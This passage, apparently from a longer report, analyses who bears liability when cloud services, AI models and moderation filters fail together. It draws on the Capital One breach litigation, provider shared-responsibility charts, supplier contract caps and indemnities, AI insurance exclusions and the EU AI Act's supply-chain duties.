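Canadians affected by the same breach sued in several provinces, with very different results:

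| Where | Claims against Capital One | Claims against Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Struck out | Struck out |
| Quebec | Going ahead | Going ahead |
| British Columbia | Allowed as a class action in 2022 | Not part of the case |

The plaintiffs lost on nearly every point at the Court of Appeal for Ontario in *Del Giudice v. Thompson* (2024). They had expanded a simple complaint about a data breach into 19 legal claims worth $240 billion, and the court found none of them viable. It held that the plaintiffs had not alleged that AWS provided them any service, since they "did not know of the existence of Amazon Web". They also could not rely on the rules on defective products, because those require a physical product that injures its user and the plaintiffs' loss was purely financial. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal in September 2024. The plaintiffs owed C$1.225 million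 of the companies' legal costs for the first hearing alone.

The plaintiffs were partly responsible for this. The first judge thought they might have had a reasonably strong breach-of-contract case against the bank, but they hadn't brought it in that form. He did not suggest a similar case against Amazon, with which they had no contract.

Quebec's courts took another view of the missing contract. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2023), Justice Bernard Tremblay noted that the province's privacy law imposes duties on businesses that hold personal information, and does not limit those duties to cases where there is a contract. Amazon argued that only the company that collected the data was responsible, citing guidance from Canada's privacy commissioner that a business remains responsible for data it passes to a supplier. Tremblay answered that the guidance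 keeps that business responsible but does not excuse the supplier.

He also thought that AWS's website, which called cloud security "our highest priority", was addressed to the Canadian public. Amazon objected that the site was meant for businesses. That seems right, because people applying for a credit card are not looking to buy cloud services. The argument from the privacy law is much stronger.

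Tremblay had to decide only whether the plaintiffs had an arguable case, so his judgment doesn't establish that Amazon did anything wrong. He doubted that the two companies could be jointly liable in the strictest sense, but left that question to the trial judge. Quebec's Court of Appeal later rejected both companies' appeals and widened the range of losses the class could claim. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the matter on 19 March 2026, according to its docket for *Michael Royer, et al. v. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)*, so the class action can proceed.

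A safety vendor might also hold personal information if it runs the homework app's filter on its own servers and stores the pupils' messages. If those messages leaked, a Quebec court could apply the same reasoning to the vendor. The vendor's duty would be to keep the messages secure, so it would not help a pupil who was harmed because the filter misread one.

### What the chart could not decide

None of the people whose data leaked had agreed to AWS's shared-responsibility chart. AWS tells customers that their responsibilities also depend on "applicable laws and regulations". Those laws differed between Ontario and Quebec, even though the firewall and the permissions were the same.

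The chart also didn't end the argument between the two companies. Tremblay observed that each had said more than once that the other was ultimately responsible, and expected them to end up in litigation. A list of tasks can show that the customer sets permissions, but not how much of the loss came from a bad permission and how much from a design that made the permission dangerous. Whether either company has to pay the other depends on their contract, not on the list.

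The chart is more useful before anything goes wrong. A new customer can find "decide who may read the data" on it and assign the job to someone. A small company with no security staff may first learn from the chart that the job exists.

### Settings that customers cannot manage

A common criticism is that cloud providers leave customers with more settings than they can safely manage. AWS advises customers to read the security chapter for each service they use, work out which laws apply to them and have their systems reviewed. That is sensible advice, but following it could take a small company weeks, and a large one can follow it and still make mistakes. Capital One employed specialists, had spent years moving to the cloud and had publicly presented a cloud-security tool, Cloud Custodian, with Amazon in 2016, yet it still gave a firewall broad access to its files. A four-person app company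 could probably make the same mistake.

Google Cloud's reply to this criticism is "shared fate". Google still divides the tasks, but says a provider should help customers with their part instead of just telling them what it is. It offers secure default settings, tested templates and continuing advice, and has worked with insurers on cover for its cloud customers.

Defaults matter most here, because people who don't understand a setting tend to leave it alone. A careless customer will get an error message if a new firewall can read nothing until somebody grants it access, but could have a breach if the firewall can read everything from the start. Despite the name "shared fate", Google does not agree to cover a customer's losses whenever the customer gets a setting wrong, and a bank can't use a template to work out which of its old files it should have deleted.

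Under shared fate, the safety vendor would give the homework app a moderation cut-off suited to children, test conversations, and a warning when an update changes the scores. The app would very likely be safer, but the vendor would take on the legal risk of choosing a customer's cut-off, so its lawyers may prefer the plain chart.

### Charts for AI

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model keeps the three levels of cloud service and adds three layers of an AI system. The platform layer contains the model and the machines it runs on, the application layer contains the product built around the model, and the usage layer covers the people who use the product. The platform needs a safety system that screens what goes into the model and what comes out. The application needs its own safety system, which also checks the material that the application adds to a user's message.

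A company that installs its own model on rented servers has to provide both safety systems. If it uses a model that Microsoft hosts, Microsoft provides the first and the company still needs the second. A company that buys a finished assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot gets both, and is mainly responsible for its users, data and rules for acceptable use. Customers using hosted models can adjust the cut-offs of Microsoft's filter, but turning it off altogether has required Microsoft's approval.

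So Microsoft tells customers which safety systems to expect and which to build. The chart does not separately assign responsibility for choosing the filter's cut-off, recording its decisions or responding when a harmful answer gets through. It also lists only two parties, Microsoft and the customer. If the homework app bought its filter elsewhere, the app company, as the customer, would be responsible for the safety vendor's work.

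In July 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its AI Controls Matrix, which is more detailed than Microsoft's chart. It contains 243 control objectives, which are statements of what an organisation should have in place. It recognises five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the "orchestrated service provider", the application provider and the customer. The matrix indicates which of them would typically own or share a control. It also has sections on logging and security incidents, which the chart leaves out.

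A safety vendor has no role of its own in the matrix either. The closest fit is probably the orchestrated service provider, which supplies ready-made services that connect models to applications. But that role is broad, and a company that only scores messages has little in common with one that runs the whole connection between an app and its model. An app company using the matrix would have to decide which of the role's tasks to ask its safety vendor about.

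The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead lists the integration of other companies' components among twelve risks in its 2024 Generative AI Profile. It recommends, for instance, that organisations plan for failures in suppliers' systems. The profile helps an application company identify risks, but it is less helpful for settling a dispute, because it describes what an organisation should do about its suppliers and does not assign responsibility for filtering, cut-offs or logs to named parties.

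All three documents are voluntary, but a family might still use them in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done, much as Marriott's guests used Accenture's contract with Starwood.

### Where the comparison with storage fails

A cloud customer can use software to list every file a server is allowed to read. Capital One could therefore have discovered before the attack in March 2019 that its firewall had access to credit-card applications. An application company can look up a safety filter's cut-off, but it has to estimate from samples how much harm gets past the filter, and the answer depends on the model whose output the filter checks.

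Suppose again that the homework app's filter misses 5% of blatantly harmful answers and 55% of veiled ones. If 90% of the old model's harmful answers are blatant, the filter misses 10% of all its harmful answers. The model provider then releases a new version that has learned to avoid blatant answers, so only half of its harmful answers are blatant. The filter now misses 30% (half of 5% plus half of 55%). The vendor has not changed the filter and the app company has not moved the cut-off, so an inspector who compared the settings before and after would find no difference.

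The new model may be an improvement. If it gives harmful answers a quarter as often as the old one, fewer of them reach pupils, despite the worse miss rate. But if it gives them just as often, three times as many get through. The app company can't use its own settings or either supplier's half of the chart to tell which has happened.

This contrast makes cloud security look slightly tidier than it is. Capital One's breach also came from a combination of faults, since the firewall's fault would have done much less damage without the excessive permission. And people don't always inspect the settings they can, as the bank's auditors showed. But an investigator could identify both faults afterwards, and someone was responsible for each. The homework app may have no such fault, only two parts that work together less well than they used to.

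A chart for the homework app would therefore need an extra column for what each company depends on from the others:

| Task | Natural owner | What the owner needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | Safety vendor | Examples of harmful answers that this model gives |
| Choosing the cut-offs | Application company | Notice before the filter's scores change |
| Keeping logs | Each company, for its own part | A common reference number for each message |
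| Responding to an incident | Application company | The filter's scores and the version of the model |
| Testing the filter and model together | Application company | Notice of every new version, and time to test it |

A shared reference number is a small addition that could save a lot of work. If three companies each keep a perfect log but number the messages differently, somebody has to match the entries by time and wording to find out whether the filter scored the answer that the pupil saw.

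The last row, a test of the two parts together, is the one that AWS's list lacks.

### What agent developers disclose

The customer in any of these charts needs information from its suppliers to do its own part. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, gives some idea of how much of this information is public. It covers 30 prominent AI agents, including ones that browse the web or write software. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

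Thirteen of the agents operated with the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may behave differently when given a browser, a password and a forty-step task, and the developer who added those is the one who can test for this.

Most of the agents outside China ran on models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each provider wrote its safety report about the model, probably before the agent existed. If an agent developer points customers only to that report, they learn about just one row of the chart.

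The index covers what developers had made public by the end of 2025, so a missing result doesn't mean nobody ran the test. Some developers may show results to large customers in private, and several may have published more since. But the makers of a homework app have to rely on the public record unless they are big enough to ask for test results before signing, and for most of these agents that record contained nothing on safety testing.

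## Supplier contracts and insurance: who ends up paying

A company too small to ask for test results before signing is usually also too small to negotiate the contract, so it accepts the supplier's standard terms. If it later has to compensate an injured user, the clauses that matter most are the warranty (a promise about what the product will do), the liability cap (the most that one side can recover from the other) and the indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims).

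### A model provider, a cloud platform and a safety vendor

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover the use of its Claude models in other companies' products. They took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, and still applied in November 2026. AWS (2026) sets terms for many AI services, including Bedrock, its platform for building on language models, and Comprehend, one of the services in the hate-speech audit. Guardrails AI's *Terms of Use* (2025) come from a vendor of ready-made and custom safety checks for AI applications.

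| | Anthropic | AWS | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | June 2025 | May 2026 | August 2025 |
| Main disclaimer | No promise of accuracy | Not for systems that could cause serious injury | No promise of accuracy |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | In a separate customer agreement | 12 months' fees |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims over output from listed services | Intellectual property claims under US law |
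| Customer's duties | Check that answers suit the use; warn users they may be wrong | Obey the law; get parents' consent where required | Check that results suit the use |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for new terms | "Reasonable efforts" before scheduled upgrades | 30 days for new terms |
| Logs | No right to the supplier's records | Customer must keep records to use the indemnity | Customer can export its own data |

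Anthropic disclaims any promise that its models' answers are "accurate, complete or error-free". Guardrails AI does the same for its product's results, including filter decisions, so it does not break a contractual promise when a filter passes a dangerous answer. The app company could still claim that either supplier was negligent, but both suppliers' liability caps apply to negligence claims.

AWS's disclaimer makes customers responsible for any liability from using its AI services in critical systems "that may lead to serious bodily injury or death". A homework app is unlikely to count as one, but an alert that tells a counsellor a pupil may be suicidal could. Paying AWS's consultants to build the alert would give the customer little protection, because customers remain "solely responsible for testing" what the consultants deliver, and if the work is unprofessional, AWS only has to redo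 it or refund the fee.

Some clauses seem to be copied from ordinary software contracts. Guardrails AI's customers guarantee that the data they submit will not be "deceptive, obscene, pornographic or unlawful", although filters exist largely to catch such material. Read literally, this clause puts the app company in breach whenever a pupil types something obscene and the app sends it to be checked, though a court might well refuse to read it that way. The same terms allow only "internal business use", which fits poorly with using the filter in a public app. The *Terms of Service* (2024) of Gray Swan, another safety vendor, are clearer on this point, because they require a separate agreement before a company can use the service in products for its own customers.

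The 30 days' notice covers changes to the contract's wording, not new versions of the model or filter. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement went a little further by requiring OpenAI to tell customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. But an update that shifts a filter's scores doesn't clearly reduce what the filter can do, even if customers have to reset their cut-offs.

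OpenAI also promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. Its liability cap, like Guardrails AI's, did not apply to gross negligence, which Delta alleges against CrowdStrike. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, though it applies only as far as the law allows. OpenAI offered customers a yearly copy of its security audit, but that would not show how its filter scored a particular message.

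OpenAI replaced this agreement on 1 January 2026, but the new one keeps the cap at twelve months' spending, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026). Under the 2025 wording, the cap was everything the customer had paid OpenAI over those twelve months. An app company that used only OpenAI's free moderation filter would have paid nothing, so in most cases it could have recovered nothing.

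### Indemnities in both directions

All of these suppliers promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's complaint that an answer copied its textbook. Anthropic and AWS put no cap on this promise, which does not cover a child's injury.

Even the copyright protection is less secure when an app combines products from different companies. Anthropic will not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service with somebody else's technology. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter, because the protection does not apply if the customer used the output in combination with another company's products, whether or not the combination caused the problem. The protection also does not apply if the customer failed to use "any relevant citation, filtering or safety features" that OpenAI provides. An app company that bought its filter elsewhere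 could fail both conditions if they are read literally. OpenAI may read them more narrowly, but a cautious lawyer might still advise buying the model and the filter from the same company, even though an outside filter may be more likely to catch the model's mistakes.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets more specific conditions. A customer whose app writes open-ended text with a model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service must switch on two filters, one for copyrighted text and one for attempts to get around the safeguards. The customer must also test the app for copied material and keep the report. If the app shows answers before the filter has finished checking them, the commitment does not cover text that the filter later flags as copied. Customers usually get six months to meet a new requirement. According to SAMexpert, customers must now follow Microsoft's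 published safeguards even if they leave the default settings alone.

Microsoft offers cover in return for careful use of a filter. A safety vendor could similarly promise to cover injuries caused by content its filter missed, if the customer used the recommended cut-off, tested the finished app and kept its logs. None of the standard terms described here include such an offer.

Customers also make promises to their suppliers, and these are broader. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to cover its losses from other people's claims related to their applications. Guardrails AI's customers must cover claims arising from their use of its results. Neither promise has a cap. If the injured pupil's family sued the filter vendor instead of the app company, the vendor could therefore try to recover the full amount from the app company. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to their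 users' inputs, which might include a pupil's question, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

Articles on AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% promise to comply with the law. Both figures come from *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, by Olga Mack, who is affiliated with CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology. Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and compared AI vendors with sellers of ordinary online software:

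| Contract term | AI vendors | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor promises to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts, so the 88% is less remarkable than it seems. AI and ordinary software contracts differ much more in what vendors promise. Two separate figures are both 17% and are easy to confuse.

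Nobody can check these percentages from what Mack published, because the article describes "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors" without saying how many. The article is also undated, but a related one that used TermScout's data, Mack (2025), *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*, appeared on 31 March 2025. The percentages for AI vendors could all come from a sample of 24 contracts (21 out of 24 is 88%, and 4 out of 24 is 17%), but they would also fit many larger samples. An earlier study of TermScout's data, Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), did report its sample sizes, which were 880 vendors' standard contracts, 117 customers' standard contracts and 289 negotiated agreements.

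The 88% figure has also changed as others have repeated it. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* attributes it to the law firm Jones Walker and says that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's subscription fee. Mack gives no such amount. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* puts the usual cap for online software at twelve months' fees, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Guardrails AI also use.

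### A €2 million judgment

Suppose a court orders the homework app's makers to pay an injured pupil €2 million. The makers pay €60,000 a year for the filter and €200,000 for the model, and each supplier's liability is capped at twelve months' fees. They can recover at most €260,000, or 13% of the award, and must pay the other €1.74 million themselves. If only the filter vendor was at fault, they can recover at most €60,000. Some caps count only fees already paid. Under such caps, if the app launched three months before the accident, the makers could recover at most €65,000 from the two suppliers combined.

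Now suppose that a judge would hold the filter vendor responsible for 30% of the loss, the model provider for 20% and the app company for 50%. Different contracts would divide the €2 million like this:

| Contract terms | Filter vendor pays | Model provider pays | App company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | €600,000 | €400,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Both caps at one month's fees | €5,000 | €16,667 | €1,978,333 |
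| Both caps at twelve months' fees | €60,000 | €200,000 | €1,740,000 |
| Both caps at five years' fees | €300,000 | €400,000 | €1,300,000 |
| Twelve-month caps, but the filter vendor indemnifies the app company for the vendor's own share | €600,000 | €200,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Twelve-month caps, but the filter vendor indemnifies the app company for the whole award | €2,000,000 | €0 | €0 |

A cap of five years' fees covers the model provider's whole share but only half of the filter vendor's. The cheaper a component is, the less closely a fee-based cap matches the damage the component can cause.

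The last row is ideal for the app company only if the filter vendor has €2 million. A new vendor might not have that much, so a promise to pay less from a well-insured vendor could be worth more. A copyright indemnity would not change any of these figures.

All the rows with caps are optimistic, because they depend on the app company being able to prove that its suppliers broke the contract or were careless. The suppliers could also argue that compensation the app company pays to others is an "indirect" loss, a category that Anthropic, OpenAI and Guardrails AI all exclude, with some exceptions.

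The caps do not reduce what the pupil is owed, because the pupil never agreed to them and EU product liability law bars companies from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. But an app company that has to pay €1.74 million may go bankrupt before it does. The family may then have to sue the suppliers directly, and the app company's promises to indemnify those suppliers would be worth very little.

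### Arguments for and against caps

A filter vendor charges each customer a modest fee, has many customers, and often controls neither the cut-off nor who uses the app. Under Guardrails AI's terms, both sides acknowledge that its prices "have been set" in reliance on the limits to its liability. Without a cap on liability, one mistake could ruin a vendor. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers paying €60,000 a year each, and a faulty update leads to judgments of €2 million each against 50 of them. If the vendor is responsible for 30% of each judgment, it owes €30 million, or half its annual revenue. If its liability to each customer is capped at twelve months' fees, it owes at most €3 million.

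Vendors can more easily price in losses that hit one customer at a time. If one customer in a hundred faces such a judgment each year, the vendor's uncapped share averages €6,000 per customer, a tenth of the fee. Many app companies would probably pay that much extra. The argument for caps is therefore strongest where a single failure can hit many customers at once, as CrowdStrike's update did.

Critics can answer that caps weaken the vendor's incentive to improve the filter. Suppose an improvement would cost €2,000 per customer and halve the yearly risk of a judgment from 1% to 0.5%, preventing an average of €10,000 in damages per customer each year. The vendor itself would save only €300 a year with the cap, which gives it little financial reason to make the improvement, but €3,000 without the cap, which would cover the cost in the first year.

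Competition may also push vendors to improve, but customers have trouble rewarding a better filter when they cannot see most of what it misses. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, though, the app company would have less reason to choose a careful cut-off or test the finished app.

Contracts can partly avoid both problems by setting different limits for different failures. Pinsent Masons reports that customers increasingly get a higher limit, or "super-cap", for particular breaches, such as a supplier training its models on customer data when the contract forbids it. A filter vendor could accept a super-cap for releasing an untested update or hiding a known fault, and keep the ordinary cap for messages that even a well-made filter would sometimes miss. In some cases the EU's AI Act requires a written agreement with a supplier, but it leaves the size of the cap to negotiation, which favours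 large customers.

### What insurance adds

Mack suggests that insurance could cover some of the losses that suppliers don't. With a policy that paid up to €1 million, the app company would bear about €1 million of the award itself. The insurer would normally take over the app company's claims against its suppliers, but the same caps would apply, so the two could recover no more than €260,000 between them from the suppliers.

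Such cover has become less certain. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drew up optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for harms like defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the liability of company directors. Insurers share some of filter vendors' worries, since one faulty model can lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

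Other companies have started to sell cover made for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The policy would suit an app company whose filter got worse after an update, but it would be less useful to one whose filter had always missed 10% of harmful answers, or whose chatbot gave one disastrous answer while its average accuracy stayed the same.

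Policies for professional mistakes often exclude bodily injury because general liability insurance usually covers it. If the app company's general policy has the broad AI exclusion, both policies may exclude an injury to a pupil who breathes in gas after following the app's advice.

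## The EU AI Act: duties of companies along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties that apply before anyone is hurt, whereas contracts and insurance divide the loss afterwards. Public authorities enforce these duties. The Act determines which company must show that a composed system works and which others must help. It does not compensate victims, which is left to the Product Liability Directive and national law. The Act dates from 2024, and an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of its rules on suppliers and came into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

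### A recruitment tool and its suppliers

In an invented example, employers in the EU use a recruitment tool that asks applicants to type answers to questions. A bought filter removes abusive answers, a bought language model scores the rest, and the employer sees a ranked list. All of it runs on a rented cloud. One applicant writes about volunteering for a gay charity. The filter tends to give higher abuse scores to sentences containing the word "gay", as moderation services have done in tests, so it blocks her answer. The model receives a blank answer and ranks her near the bottom.

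Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines the provider of an AI system as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The company that assembled the recruitment tool is therefore its provider, although it trained neither the model nor the filter. The tool is high-risk because it is used in hiring. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

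| Company | Position under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's maker | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Test, document, log and monitor the whole tool |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign people to oversee the tool |
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model and help the tool's maker |
| Filter vendor | Supplier, and probably provider of an AI system that is not high-risk | Help the tool's maker |
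| Cloud host | Supplier of a service | Help the tool's maker |

The maker's duties cover the parts it bought as well as those it built. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If blocking the charity answer amounted to unlawful discrimination, the maker might have to report it.

### How a customer becomes the provider

A company can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25(1), which the European Commission's *Article 25* shows with the 2026 changes marked, this happens if a company does any of the following:

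- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency that sells the recruitment tool under its own brand becomes the provider, although the agency and the maker can divide the duties differently by contract.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An employer that replaces the filter with its own might do this, but one that moves the cut-off within a range the maker has already assessed should not.
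- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer does this if it tells a general office assistant to rank applicants, or if it runs applicants' letters through a moderation filter and discards every letter that scores above 0.5.

An employer that uses a moderation filter in this way probably still thinks of itself as a customer. As the provider, it has to test and document a system it did not build and may not understand. That is a heavy burden, but the employer at least knows what it is using the filter for, which the vendor may not know.

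### What the original supplier must hand over

When a customer takes over as provider, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate. The 2026 amendment specified that this includes providing technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing and validation. If the moderation vendor knew that the word "gay" raises its filter's scores, it would have to tell the employer.

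A vendor that had never tested for this would have nothing to disclose. The right to technical access partly makes up for that, because the employer could run its own test by sending pairs of sentences that differ by one word to the filter, as researchers did in the hate-speech audit.

The vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that does so anyway still becomes the provider, but has no right to the vendor's help. (Read literally, the opt-out cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the vendor's own role as provider. The reason given for it concerns only cooperation, so that was probably not the intention.)

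Vendors have good reason to add such a sentence to their terms of service, but it may not be enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address when a system is high-risk from the start. If a supplier presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms would not protect a vendor whose sales page shows its filter sorting job applications. That vendor would itself be the provider of a high-risk system, so opting out of Article 25(2) would gain it little.

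The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

### The written agreement

The recruitment tool's maker built its own system from bought parts rather than taking over someone else's, so it relies on Article 25(4). This provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component used in it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provision covers the model provider, the filter vendor and the cloud host.

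The Act does not list what the agreement should contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what suppliers might provide for several of the provider's duties. Schnurr is a professor of information systems who wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. For the recruitment tool's filter, his suggestions would work out roughly like this:

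| Duty of the tool's maker | What it needs from the filter vendor |
|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | The filter's intended purpose, the risks the vendor found and what it did about them |
| Check data for bias (Article 10) | The kinds of text that trained the filter, and the results of any bias tests |
| Keep logs (Article 12) | The filter's own records of applicants' answers |
| Reach suitable accuracy (Article 15) | Error rates, and the conditions in which they get worse |
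| Monitor the tool after sale (Article 72) | Notice of updates and newly discovered faults |
| Investigate serious incidents (Article 73) | Prompt answers, and warnings about similar incidents at other customers |

Suppliers usually offer much less than this in their standard terms. Schnurr notes that a provider who uses a component over the internet typically cannot see the supplier's logs. For example, the maker of the recruitment tool might know that the charity answer never reached the model, but not what score the filter gave it.

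A written agreement doesn't have to be individually negotiated. A vendor could write one standard annex for all its customers with high-risk systems, as long as the annex included the error rates. This would be cheaper for everyone.

The agreement also leaves the tool's maker responsible for testing the filter and model together. Article 15 requires the whole tool to be accurate, so the maker has to find out what happens when the filter passes a blank to the model. An app that graded pupils for a school might be high-risk, but a homework app that only answers questions probably would not be, and its makers would then have no right to such an agreement.

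### Free filters and open licences

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence. If the recruitment tool uses an open-source filter, the filter's developers don't have to sign a written agreement with the tool's maker or help it. The maker still has every duty of a provider, but it can keep the logs itself if it runs the filter on its own servers.

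A free filter is not necessarily exempt. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI does not release the model under an open licence. Schnurr makes the same point about web services that anyone can use for free. A filter with downloadable weights may not be exempt either. Meta releases Llama Guard under its own licence, which restricts how people may use it, so a regulator might not regard it as open-source.

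The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A filter that only sorts text into categories is probably not a general-purpose model, even if its developers built it from one. The exemption applies to the supplier, not its customer, so the recruitment tool would still be subject to the high-risk rules even if its maker published the entire tool under an open licence.

### What model providers must document

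Model providers have separate duties under Article 53, whether or not anyone uses their model in a high-risk system. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. They must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the duties to inform those companies and to keep technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

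The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a documentation template. Schnurr considers it a natural starting point for what the provider of a high-risk system may ask of its model supplier. He adds that the provider may need more, because the template covers all models regardless of their use. The maker of the recruitment tool is unlikely to learn from a general description of a language model how the model ranks an applicant whose answer is missing.

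The filter vendor has no such duty if its filter only classifies text. If the vendor built the filter on another company's general-purpose model, it would receive that company's documentation under Article 53, but the Article would not require the vendor to pass anything on to the recruitment tool's maker. The maker would have to ask for that information in the written agreement.

### Fines and dates

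The original Act set no specific fine for breaking Article 25(2) or 25(4). The 2026 amendment added both to the breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for slightly larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A filter vendor with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €150,000, and a model provider with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

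The new fine may not apply to every supplier. It covers "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A model provider is clearly included. A vendor that sells a filter under its own name is probably included too, because the filter is itself an AI system. A cloud host that only rents out servers is none of these. Article 25(4) requires it to sign an agreement, but it might not face this fine for refusing.

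Most of these rules do not apply yet. The dates below come from the amended Act and *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Model providers' documentation | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
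| High-risk rules for the recruitment tool, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in toys | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules for recruitment tools were due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

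The recruitment tool could stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If its maker puts it on the market before 2 December 2027, they apply only once its design changes significantly. The Act does not define a significant change. If a new version of the bought model counts as one, a supplier's update could bring the tool under the rules at a time its maker did not choose.

### Is the filter a "safety component"?

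The AI Act uses the term "safety component", which in everyday language would include a moderation filter, to help decide whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The laws cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, but not recruitment software.

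Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Since July 2026, having a safety function has explicitly meant being intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Two paragraphs that the amendment added to Article 6 refine this definition. Under paragraph 1a, a system used solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (paragraph 1b).

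The answer makes hardly any difference for the recruitment tool, which is high-risk anyway because it is used in hiring. A filter meant to protect distressed applicants from harmful messages might qualify, since the definition includes components of an AI system, but recruitment software is not on the list of regulated products. If the filter and the model together determine the ranking, the authorities are also likely to consider them together. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines cover connected AI systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

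Whether the filter counts as a safety component matters more for a talking teddy bear. The vendor sets the filter's intended purpose in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A filter advertised as protecting children from advice about self-harm would have a safety function and so would qualify. If the vendor promised only to keep conversations polite, the filter would qualify only if its failure would be dangerous.

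The European Commission interprets this danger broadly in its draft. Failure includes false negatives, meaning harmful messages that a filter misses. Harm to health includes psychological trauma serious enough to disrupt everyday life. A filter can count whether it runs remotely or inside the bear. The draft also covers a system that causes a product to "remain in an unsafe state", so a vendor would find it harder to argue, as it might in an American court, that the child was no worse off than without a filter.

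A toymaker could still answer that the filter only backs up the model's own refusals and that a missed message seldom endangers anyone, since the draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger. The word "failure" could also be a problem, because a general-purpose filter that let through Kumma's instructions for lighting a match would have worked as its vendor intended. Those instructions are harmless for adults, and the toymaker would have made the mistake by relying on that filter in a child's toy. The chat model might itself qualify as a safety component under the same test, because its answers could hurt the child.

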